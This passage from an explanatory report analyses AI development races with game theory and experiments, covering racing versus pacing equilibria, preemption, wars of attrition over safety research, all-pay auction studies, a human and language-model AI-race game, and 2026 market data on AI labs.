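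Because the hazard can change during a race, they summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is actually worth. If R is the value of racing forever, in years of current profit, then

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

As before, α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the damage from its rival's. Here α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise when both make progress.

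The effective hazard determines which behaviour is an equilibrium. If both firms pace instead of racing, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both prefer to race. A leader whose rival will race whatever happens gives up more by slowing down. Its own growth falls by (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. So racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2 and β = 1, the regions are:

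| Equilibrium behaviour | Effective hazard when g = 0.5 | Effective hazard when g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is an equilibrium, and pacing is not | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Both are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

These are *Markov perfect* equilibria, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race, not its history. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region, with g at 0.5, an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Both firms prefer pacing, which is worth 0.40, 16 percent more than the 0.345 from racing. But if Alder has a small lead and expects Birch to race forever, slowing down until Birch catches up and then racing again is worth only 0.340, so Alder races too. As in *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger turns the firms' problem into one of coordination.

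In the lowest region, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace. Both firms therefore prefer racing, even though it eventually ends in disaster and may be much worse for society than pacing.

A more dangerous technology can therefore be safer in practice. Suppose that the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and g is 0.5. Firms starting level at the threshold race until disaster strikes if the hazard is 0.4, but can pace safely forever if it is 1.1. A safety improvement that lowered the hazard from 1.1 to 0.4 could remove the firms' reason for restraint, much like the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. A faster-moving safety threshold strengthens that reason, because racing then offers less extra growth. But however close g comes to full speed, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger rises slowly enough as the leader pulls ahead. Greater patience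 also favours pacing when the danger grows as the race continues.

Because firms can restart, they can also punish each other. Both might agree to pace, with each threatening to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is believable when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. It can then sustain pacing if and only if both firms would earn at least as much by pacing as by racing. No outsider has to enforce the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that has stopped cannot punish a rival that continues.

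When firms are patient enough, other threats can sustain outcomes that are even better for them than pacing. They might take turns advancing, which is profitable because a firm with a long lead earns so much in this model. Taking turns is riskier for everyone than pacing, so what is best for the firms as a group can again differ from what outsiders would want.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

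A lab's best internal system may be well ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in their model by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys the new system. They also assume that profits and danger begin only at deployment.

A firm that secretly speeds up from g to 1 gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, where L is the lag. The rival then races as punishment, but the cheat keeps its lead. The longer the lag, the more attractive this becomes. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and the other numbers match the middle-region example, their formula gives these limits:

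| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The lags are in the model's units of time, not years. With a discount rate of 3 per unit, one unit would be 30 years for a firm that discounted the future at 10 percent a year. Even a lag of 0.09 would then be more than two and a half years, much longer than labs usually keep a finished system to themselves. The lags still show that hidden progress matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is very high, a firm would not want to speed up even if nobody could see it doing so.

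Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator working inside the company, and they mention METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their argument assumes both firms are known to be rational, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could undermine a joint stop when each firm strongly suspected the other of being unable to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that openness could make a close race more dangerous, but the states in their model could respond by cutting corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can only change speed.

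### What the firms cannot choose

Neither model lets a firm decide how much to spend on safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm chooses only when to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves at a fixed rate, at no cost to the firms and regardless of what they do. The firms can therefore fail only by going too far or too fast, not by skipping tests.

The model that UChicago Harris describes includes a choice between speed and safety, and adding that choice here would complicate the case for pacing. Two labs could release equally capable systems on schedule while one cut its safety work, and a rival watching only capabilities would see no violation. A lab that invested in advancing the shared safety threshold would protect its competitor as much as itself, so each would have a reason to leave the investment to the other.

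Both models also assume that the firms agree on the size of the danger. A firm that thought the hazard was half as high as its rival did might still see a dilemma, or no problem at all, when the rival already saw a need to coordinate. In the example with g at 0.5, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.9 would want both firms to pace, while one that estimated it at 0.45 would want both to race. Seeing each other's progress would not settle that disagreement.

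## Rushing to be first and waiting for others to pay

Two labs, Alder and Birch, may each want to release their next system first and leave the other to pay for the research that makes such systems safe. The release is then a preemption game and the research is a war of attrition, so releases come too early and safety work comes too late.

### The fear of being second

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each earn 3 a year from an old product and could launch a new one. Launching today would cost 50, but the cost falls continuously at 30 percent a year as the technology matures. If only one firm has the new product, it earns 5 a year and its rival earns 2. If both have it, each earns 4. Both discount the future at 10 percent a year, and each sees immediately when the other launches.

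If the firms agreed to launch on the same day, they would do best to wait ten years. Each would then gain 2.76 in present value, compared with keeping the old products forever. But once one firm launches, the other does best to follow in year 7.7, or at once if that date has passed. Between years 5.2 and 7.7, launching first is worth more than letting the rival do so. If Alder planned to launch in year 7, Birch would launch slightly earlier, so Alder would move earlier still. This stops at year 5.2, when a launch costs so much that being first is worth no more than being second.

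Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption makes two firms' profits equal in this way. They also found that late adoption by both firms is an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. The example has such an equilibrium when a firm earns 5 alone, but not when it earns 7:

| | A firm earns 5 alone | A firm earns 7 alone |
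|---|---|---|
| First launch if the firms race | Year 5.2 | Year 2.6 |
| Gain to each firm from racing | 1.03 | −0.75 |
| Gain to each firm if both wait until year 10 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Most a firm could gain by breaking the wait | 2.32 | 3.62 |
| Can both firms wait in equilibrium? | Yes | No |

When the lone firm earns 7, the race leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the new product. The falling cost could represent faults becoming easier to find and fix. A firm in a hurry must then either pay heavily to fix the faults early or release the product with them.

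With more than two firms, profits need not be equal. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, explain that three firms can compete so intensely to be second that the second launch comes very early. To have the market to itself, a firm would have to launch even earlier. The short monopoly may not justify the cost, in which case the first two firms launch at the same time. Preemption alone can therefore produce bunched launches, which economists have often interpreted as evidence that firms learn from one another.

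### A race that the threat of ruin does not slow

None of those launches could cause a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players race to deploy AGI, and an unsafe AGI ruins both of them. Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each player 100. If the first player to deploy takes the whole prize, the players expect:

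Leader: 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6

Follower: −0.2 × 100 = −20

The leader expects to lose 6, but a player who believes its rival is about to deploy would still rather be first, because the follower expects to lose 20. The expected harm of 20 is in both payoffs, so it cancels out, as it did in Game A. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the AGI is safe and D the cost of ruin to each player. Being first is better than being second whenever πV exceeds I, which here means V above 12.5. The leader expects a profit only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which here is 37.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

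| Cost of ruin to each player | Prize above which players race | Prize above which the leader expects a profit | Prize above which deployment benefits the two jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A worse disaster widens the region but does not change when the players race. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does restrain it.

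By the same reasoning, the paper predicts that a warning disaster, large enough to frighten people but not to ruin them, would not stop the race. If the players learned only that ruin would be worse than they had thought, D would rise and their decisions would stay the same. But a real accident would probably also lower π, their confidence that the technology is safe, which does affect when they race. If π fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize would have to exceed 25, so they would still race for 30. They would stop only if π fell below one third. The paper acknowledges that a warning could work indirectly, by persuading governments to change what the players gain or lose.

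Whether the argument applies depends on what each player expects the other to do. If the chance of safety were fixed at 80 percent and Alder expected Birch never to deploy, Alder would face a loss of 6 from deploying and zero from holding back, so it would hold back too. In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that restraint could be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of being first. *Strategic Preemption* argues, however, that in a race already under way, each player should assume its rival will accelerate.

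Its assumption that AGI becomes safer at a fixed rate, whatever the players do, gives a stronger reason to expect a race. Once the chance of safety passed about 85 percent, Alder would expect a profit from deploying even without a rival. Birch could foresee this and would deploy just before that date, so Alder would deploy earlier still. If the prize stays at 30, they keep moving the date earlier until the AGI has only a one in three chance of being safe.

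The cancellation also assumes that both players' systems are equally safe, but they could differ if players chose how much to spend on safety. Suppose Alder thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and Birch's only 70 percent. Alder's expected loss from letting Birch go first would be 30 instead of 20, so Alder would race even for a tiny prize. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". If Alder instead thought Birch's AGI was 90 percent safe, it would race only for a prize above 25, or above 137.5 if ruin meant a loss of 1,000. A larger disaster therefore gives a player more reason to race if it thinks its rival is less careful than itself, and more reason to wait if it thinks its rival is more careful. A warning disaster speeds up the race if each player believes that it is the more careful one.

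The assumption of two players matters less. The paper argues that with more players, the harm would still appear in every payoff and cancel out. The players can also differ in how much they fear ruin, as long as the harm to each doesn't depend on who causes it.

The paper proposes closing the gap between racing and the joint optimum by making the leader liable or sharing the prize. With ruin at 100, the leader would have to lose an extra 200 if its AGI proved unsafe, or the follower would have to receive 40 percent of the prize. The paper suggests collecting the leader's penalty in advance as a bond, which the leader would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. If the leader forfeited the bond whether or not a disaster followed, the bond would need to be only 40, the expected harm to the two players. But no company could post a bond equal to the expected harm from a global catastrophe.

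### Safety research that everyone would rather leave to others

Safety research often benefits firms that did not pay for it. Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it, whoever pays. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies the private supply of such goods. Everyone in a village is safer once somebody slays the dragon, but each villager would prefer a neighbour to do it.

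Suppose one piece of safety research costs k to carry out and then benefits every firm by u a month forever. Each firm would do the research if it were alone, but would rather another firm paid. If Alder waits for a short time dt, it loses u · dt in benefits. In return, it earns interest of rk · dt on the money it has not spent, where r is the monthly interest rate. There is also a probability h · dt that a rival steps in, which would save Alder the whole cost k. Alder is indifferent between paying and waiting when

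u = rk + hk, so h = u/k − r

Adding firms that would benefit from the research makes it start later. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 10 and interest of 1 percent a month, h is 9 percent a month. If two firms each step in at that rate, their combined rate is 18 percent a month, and the research begins after an average of about 5.6 months. With ten firms, Alder's nine rivals must step in at a combined rate of 9 percent, so each does so at 1 percent. The combined rate for all ten is then 10 percent a month, and the average delay is 10 months.

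The research is worth 100 to each firm, so the firms' combined payoff is highest if one firm does it at once. After the cost of the research, that payoff would be 190 for two firms and 990 for ten. In the waiting game, the expected totals are only 180 and 900, the same as if every firm had paid for the research separately without delay.

A war of attrition leads most directly to underinvestment in safety when each firm waits for another to pay for it. This can happen even if the firms aren't competing for a market, don't wish each other harm, and agree completely about the danger. The longer they wait, the longer both they and outsiders are exposed to it.

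As in other wars of attrition, there are also equilibria in which one firm starts the research immediately. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm's rate of starting depends on its rival's payoffs, so if the research is worth 2 a month to Alder and 1 to Birch, Alder does it only 32 percent of the time. But if each firm has the same small chance of never paying, Alder almost always starts immediately.

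Firms often have private reasons to do safety research. A lab might gain a better product, a good reputation or an advantage in hiring. If the firm that does the research gains an extra g, its net cost is k − g, and this replaces k in the formula:

| Private gain to the firm that does the research | Average delay with two firms | Average delay with ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 months | 10 months |
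| 5 | 2.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 10 or more | None | None |

If the private gain exceeds 10 and only the first firm receives it, the research becomes a preemption game. The firms may then rush to publish before checking their results. The private effect can also be negative, for example if Alder's findings help Birch improve a competing product. A private loss of 5 would lengthen the average delay between two firms to 8.8 months.

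The theory therefore predicts that labs will neglect some kinds of safety research more than others. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system easier to sell. But a study of how a rare catastrophe might begin is unlikely to win customers, so labs have more reason to leave it to each other.

### Learning from a rival's release

Firms may prefer to let others release a technology first, because a release shows everyone whether it works. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a technology now or in a second period. A release reveals whether that firm's technology is safe. If the technology is unsafe, it causes harm for which the firm is liable, and the firm can then withdraw it. A firm that waits sees what happened to its rival and can also test its own technology privately, though the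 test may miss a danger.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the technologies are unsafe, and they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A safe technology earns 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs the same firm 1, and firms that release together split the market and the liability. The two periods count equally. A firm that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected profits:

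| | First firm keeps 60% of the market, and tests catch 75% of unsafe technologies | First firm keeps 90%, and tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |
| Neither releases early | 0.07 each | 0.14 each |
| Only one releases early | 0.04 for that firm, 0.16 for its rival | 0.16 for that firm, 0.04 for its rival |
| Equilibrium | Neither releases early | Both release early |

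In the first case, each firm waits for the other to take the risk, although together they would earn more if at least one released early. In the second case, both release early, although both would earn more if they both waited. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the first firm to release keeps more of the market, and firms can learn more from private tests about what a rival's release would show.

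Correlation between the technologies affects both problems. A lead is useful only if the rival's product also works, because otherwise the leader would have the market to itself anyway. Similar technologies are more likely to succeed together, so similarity makes a lead more valuable. Suppose tests are perfect, each technology has a 56 percent chance of being unsafe, and the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market. If the technologies are unrelated, both are safe only 19 percent of the time, and neither firm releases early. Perfect correlation raises that chance to 44 percent, and both firms release early.

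At a correlation of 0.5, the firms may both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of the first period, but if both release, each serves half the customers and bears half the loss. Choi and colleagues call the rush to release early a race driven by the fear of missing out.

When tests are imperfect, similarity also lets a firm learn more from a rival's release, which gives it more reason to wait. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity generally worsens whichever problem already exists, racing or too much waiting. AI labs that build similar systems by similar methods may therefore be more inclined to rush when the first release captures most of the market, and more inclined to wait when it does not.

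The level of danger matters here, unlike in the suicide region. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long, until the danger is so great that the firms would not release early even if they coordinated. Danger restrains the firms because only the firm that releases the technology bears the harm, through liability, so the harm does not cancel out.

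The waiting is excessive only relative to the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues show that society is better off if neither firm releases early, provided a disaster would do enough harm to society and the two periods count about equally. When each firm waits for the other to experiment on the public, outsiders may be better off than if the firms cooperated.

Choi and colleagues suggest aligning the firms' liability with the wider harm, reducing first-mover advantages, and encouraging more varied technology. The last two aims can conflict. The researchers recommend public support for open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, to reduce the advantage of being first. But if many firms built on the same open model, their systems would be more likely to fail together.

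Two of their assumptions limit how far the results apply to the worst dangers. The first is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more harm, which makes early release a useful experiment. If the first failure were irreversible, the firm would learn from it too late. The second is that firms cannot spend money to make their technologies safer, so the model does not show whether a race would reduce such spending.

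### Which game is it?

To tell which game a decision belongs to, suppose either Alder or Birch is certain to act on Monday. If Alder would rather be the one to act, it is a preemption game, and the danger is acting too early. If Alder would rather Birch acted, it is a war of attrition, and the danger is acting too late.

Holding the date fixed separates this question from whether anyone should act at all. In the suicide region, both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than have the other do it. Firms waiting for others to do safety research all want it done. When rivals are slow to notice that a firm has stopped development, each firm prefers that the other stop first, so stopping is also a war of attrition.

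Whether firms race to do safety research or wait for others to pay for it can depend on the rules. Suppose a regulator forbids firms to release a product until they have solved a particular safety problem. If the first firm to solve it can keep the solution secret for a while, it can also release first, so the research becomes part of the race. If the regulator also required firms to publish the solution immediately, they could all release at the same time, and each would prefer that another firm pay for the research.

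A reward for going first also has opposite effects in the two games. It makes a premature release more likely, but it can bring neglected safety research forward.

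## What experiments find

The equilibria in earlier sections describe players who make no mistakes and expect none from their rivals. In laboratory experiments, people play the same games for small sums of money. Compared with the equilibria, they spend too much in all-pay auctions and seem to give up too soon in wars of attrition.

### Overbidding in all-pay auctions

Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, auctioned a prize of 100 points ten times in a row to fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12 economics students. The prize was worth 5 Israeli shekels, or about $1.35. All 120 students knew what it was worth and how many rivals they had, and they heard every bid after each round.

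In equilibrium, total bids average 100 whatever the size of the group. In the experiment, they exceeded 100 in more than nine rounds out of ten. The published bids give the following averages, with the symmetric equilibrium in brackets:

| Group size | Total bids, round 1 | Total bids, round 10 | Students bidding 5 or less, round 10 | Average of the other bids, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 254 (100) | 212 (100) | 20% (37%) | 66 (39) |
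| 8 | 427 (100) | 266 (100) | 50% (65%) | 66 (35) |
| 12 | 493 (100) | 236 (100) | 67% (76%) | 59 (34) |

Too many students competed, and their bids were far too high, compared with equilibrium. Gneezy and Smorodinsky consider the share of near-zero bids close to equilibrium, but their equilibrium figures fit a cut-off for such bids of about 1 point, not 5. Winning bids averaged between 87 and 95, depending on group size, compared with 52 to 57 in equilibrium. Over the ten rounds, 102 of the 120 students lost money and only 4 made a profit.

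With experience, the students seem to have become better at deciding whether to enter, but not at deciding how much to bid. In the groups of twelve, the share who stayed out rose from about 35 percent in the first round to 70 percent by the fifth, while those who still competed bid as much as before.

Simple mistakes explain these bids better than a taste for gambling, which would have to be implausibly strong. Students in the groups of four would have to value a coin toss between 50 and 100 points as highly as a certain 93. Anderson, Goeree and Holt model such mistakes by assuming that people choose better bids more often than worse ones. A student who ought to bid nothing can only err by bidding too much, so mistakes raise total spending. The model also predicts more overbidding in larger groups, which fits the first round but not the last.

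Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, tested whether longer practice would stop bids from totalling more than the prize is worth. They had 144 students in New Zealand play 60 rounds in groups of four. Some students met new opponents every round, and others kept the same three. In a third version, groups also stayed the same, but the range of allowed bids moved down by the value of the prize, so a student who made the lowest possible bid received an amount equal to the prize instead of paying nothing. Equilibrium bids move down by the same amount, but the equilibrium is otherwise unchanged.

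| Version | Average spending in rounds 1–10, as a share of the prize | Rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|
| New opponents each round | 215% | 125% |
| Same opponents | 177% | 116% |
| Same opponents, lower scale | 163% | 100% |

In the third version, spending is measured from the new lowest bid. Lugovskyy and colleagues suspected that people who come to an auction want to take part, and that bidding zero feels like not doing so. When the lowest bid earned money, students with fixed opponents chose it 44 percent of the time, up from 31 percent, and average overspending eventually disappeared. The evidence for this explanation is modest, since the difference in spending between the second and third versions is significant only at the 10 percent level. In every version, some students kept bidding more than the prize was worth, which is never the best choice.

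According to Lugovskyy and colleagues, only one earlier experiment with a known prize had avoided widespread overbidding. Potters, de Vries and van Winden ran it in 1998 with two players per auction, 30 rounds, and budgets only slightly larger than the prize. Any of these features could explain the lack of widespread overbidding. The evidence that people overspend thus comes mainly from groups of four or more with large budgets, and may apply less to a race between two firms or two states.

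Differences in ability also affect effort. Andreoni and Brownback, in *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, compared auctions with two bidders and one prize to auctions with twenty bidders and ten prizes. In the larger auctions, less skilled bidders tried less hard and more skilled bidders tried harder. A weak bidder in a pair may happen to face someone weaker, but one in a group of twenty will probably finish in the bottom half, and so may be discouraged even though half the bidders win.

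### Less fighting in wars of attrition

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007) tested both games. Their subjects overbid in all-pay auctions, as in other studies, but systematically underbid in wars of attrition. Some of the wars of attrition unfolded over time, while in others each player chose a maximum bid in advance.

The payment rules may explain part of the contrast. Suppose two players would each bid 50, but mistakes move one bid up to 80 and the other down to 20. In an all-pay auction, each player pays their own bid, so total spending is still 100. In a war of attrition, the contest ends when the first player quits, so each pays 20 and total spending falls to 40.

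Players may also refuse to risk more than the prize is worth. In the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, they never bid more than that. But in the equilibrium of the symmetric war of attrition with a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 a month, 37 percent of players plan to stay for more than ten months if their rival does. If players followed this equilibrium but never stayed past ten months, their average combined spending would fall from 10 to about 8.6.

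Neither explanation is an experimental finding, and the second calls for caution because guests in dollar auctions often bid more than the prize is worth. The difference may be that a guest can retake the lead with one small bid, while a player in a war of attrition has to keep paying without knowing when the rival will quit.

If people do quit early, a contest in which staying in is dangerous would end sooner than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. Likewise, when firms wait for each other to pay for safety research, one of them would pay sooner.

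### An AI race with Safe and Unsafe moves

Unlike the experiments above, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) let players choose how careful to be. It paired people online and had them play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

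The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

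The main analysis covers 338 people: 97 with a ceiling of 10 percent, 105 with 60 percent and 136 with 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players limited to four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulation's predictions at its main setting. The next table compares these predictions with what people did after the first round.

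| Ceiling on the chance of a setback | Expected points each if both always play Safe | If both always play Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe moves | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 2% | 56% |

At a ceiling of 10 percent, the players earn slightly more if both play Unsafe than if both play Safe, so they face no dilemma. The dilemma appears at 60 percent, where both play Unsafe throughout in equilibrium even though they would earn more than twice as much if both played Safe.

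At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe. This result depends on an odd feature of the game: against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player can play Safe once, stay half a step behind for the rest of the race, and never face a setback. That earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival. Losing on purpose would not protect a player from a disaster that harmed everyone in the race.

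People were more careful than predicted at the two lower ceilings and much more reckless at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the ceilings of 60 and 90 percent, and found no difference between them. People played Unsafe more often at 10 percent, but this is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers added that version later and recruited separately for it. South Africans made up 69 percent of its players, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two versions. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

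Shares this close to one half may also mean that many people chose almost at random. The simulation fits the data best when payoffs barely influence which strategies spread.

### How much does falling behind matter?

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. The odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Players also took a separate test of their attitude to risk, choosing among gambles for real money, but the results predicted almost nothing about their moves in the game.

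The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show a slight opposite pattern, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

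In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players got ahead by playing Unsafe rather than by being assigned a lead, so habitually reckless people tended to be in front. This could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind, like the one in Liu's model. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they describe them as associations, not proof of cause.

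The experiment also cannot show how much recklessness competition causes, because every player had a rival and Unsafe moves paid more in each round whatever the rival did. A version with no rival, or with a smaller prize for winning, would show how many people play Unsafe without the pressure of a race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent.

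OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, at 54 percent, but it played differently. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next move, the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

Most of the other models repeated a few patterns of play, while people varied widely. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the races. People's races included all eleven, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe nearly always when the ceiling was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. It played Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, which implies that it also mostly played Safe at 60 percent. Playing this way is close to what would be best for the two players jointly. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, played Unsafe between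 12 and 15 percent of the time at every ceiling.

Pham and colleagues varied the models' instructions, describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models they tested this way, going from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers also ran races of three, four and five players with two of OpenAI's models, and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect.

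A language model can make moves that look sensible without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. They did not run this test on the seven models above, so it is unclear how well those models understand the game. These experiments are a poor guide to how people would race, and their results depend heavily on how the prompt describes the company.

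### What carries over to firms and states

The all-pay experiments are probably most relevant to races that happen only once, because overbidding was worst in the first rounds and fell as students lost money. Labs cannot repeat the race to the first AGI, although their managers and investors have experience of other contests. The suggestion that people dislike sitting out an auction may apply even more strongly to a company founded to build AGI. But a company, unlike the students, has directors and lenders who can stop it from bidding.

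Overbidding would make a race more dangerous if firms compete by cutting corners, as in Games A and B. If they compete by spending money, overbidding mainly costs their investors money, unless the extra spending also brings dangerous capabilities sooner.

The AI-race experiment is closer to the subject but leaves out shared harm. A reckless rival could harm a careful player only by winning the prize, much like the situation of the banks and insurers in Abraham's model. If the rival's recklessness could ruin both players, people might hold back out of concern for each other, or they might give up on caution because their own restraint would no longer keep them safe. The experiment cannot show which would happen.

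The stakes were also tiny. Someone playing for £2 may accept a 50 percent risk of losing it because they are bored, which is weak evidence of how a board would act when risking its company, or a government when risking its population. Organisations can also spend months on a decision and hire people to calculate the odds, which should reduce careless mistakes but does not remove the incentive to race.

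The finding most likely to carry over to real labs is that people respond to a rival's choice of Safe or Unsafe by choosing the same. It does not depend on the details of this game, since people also often copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to respond to each other in a similar way to sustain a slower pace. But players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a lab can see what its competitors release but usually has to guess how carefully they built it.

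## Which assumptions fail for real technology races

### One prize that lasts

In an all-pay auction, one player takes the whole prize, but several AI developers were earning money at once in 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed ahead of a stock market listing, sets out its finances. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different AI models, Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending and its competitors shared the rest.

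Leads among paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also been short, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

How much this matters for safety depends on who can cause a disaster. Games A and B both had two equal firms, with the whole prize going to the more reckless one. Suppose instead that the winner gets a share w of the prize and the loser gets the rest. In Game A, where only the winner can cause a disaster, nothing improves. As long as w is above one half, a tiny increase in recklessness still buys the larger share, so both firms still abandon safety. In Game B, where either firm can cause a disaster, sharing the prize has the same effect as replacing the cost of a disaster, d, with

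(d + 1 − w) / (2w − 1)

With d = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Winner's share of the prize | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 75% | 100% | 31% |
| 60% | 100% | 13% |

The loser in Game B now has something to protect, and each firm has less to gain by winning. Gan finds a similar effect. In his main scenario, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 49 percent if the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half.

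However, today's market may be a poor guide to the prize that labs think they are racing for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If a lead in that research makes it easier to stay ahead, a lab that takes the lead could keep it permanently. Short product cycles also increase the revenue lost to delay. When a model earns most of its money in its first six months, three extra months of testing sacrifice a lot of revenue.

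### Losers who get nothing and learn nothing

According to Hürriyet Daily News, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Open models handled 13 percent of the text on Vercel in April and more than half in August. Some competitors may also learn directly from the leader. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, those customers probably include labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

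Some competitors profit when Anthropic wins, as Google and Amazon do because they are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this lowers Google's enmity towards Anthropic, and the leader takes more safety precautions when enmity is lower.

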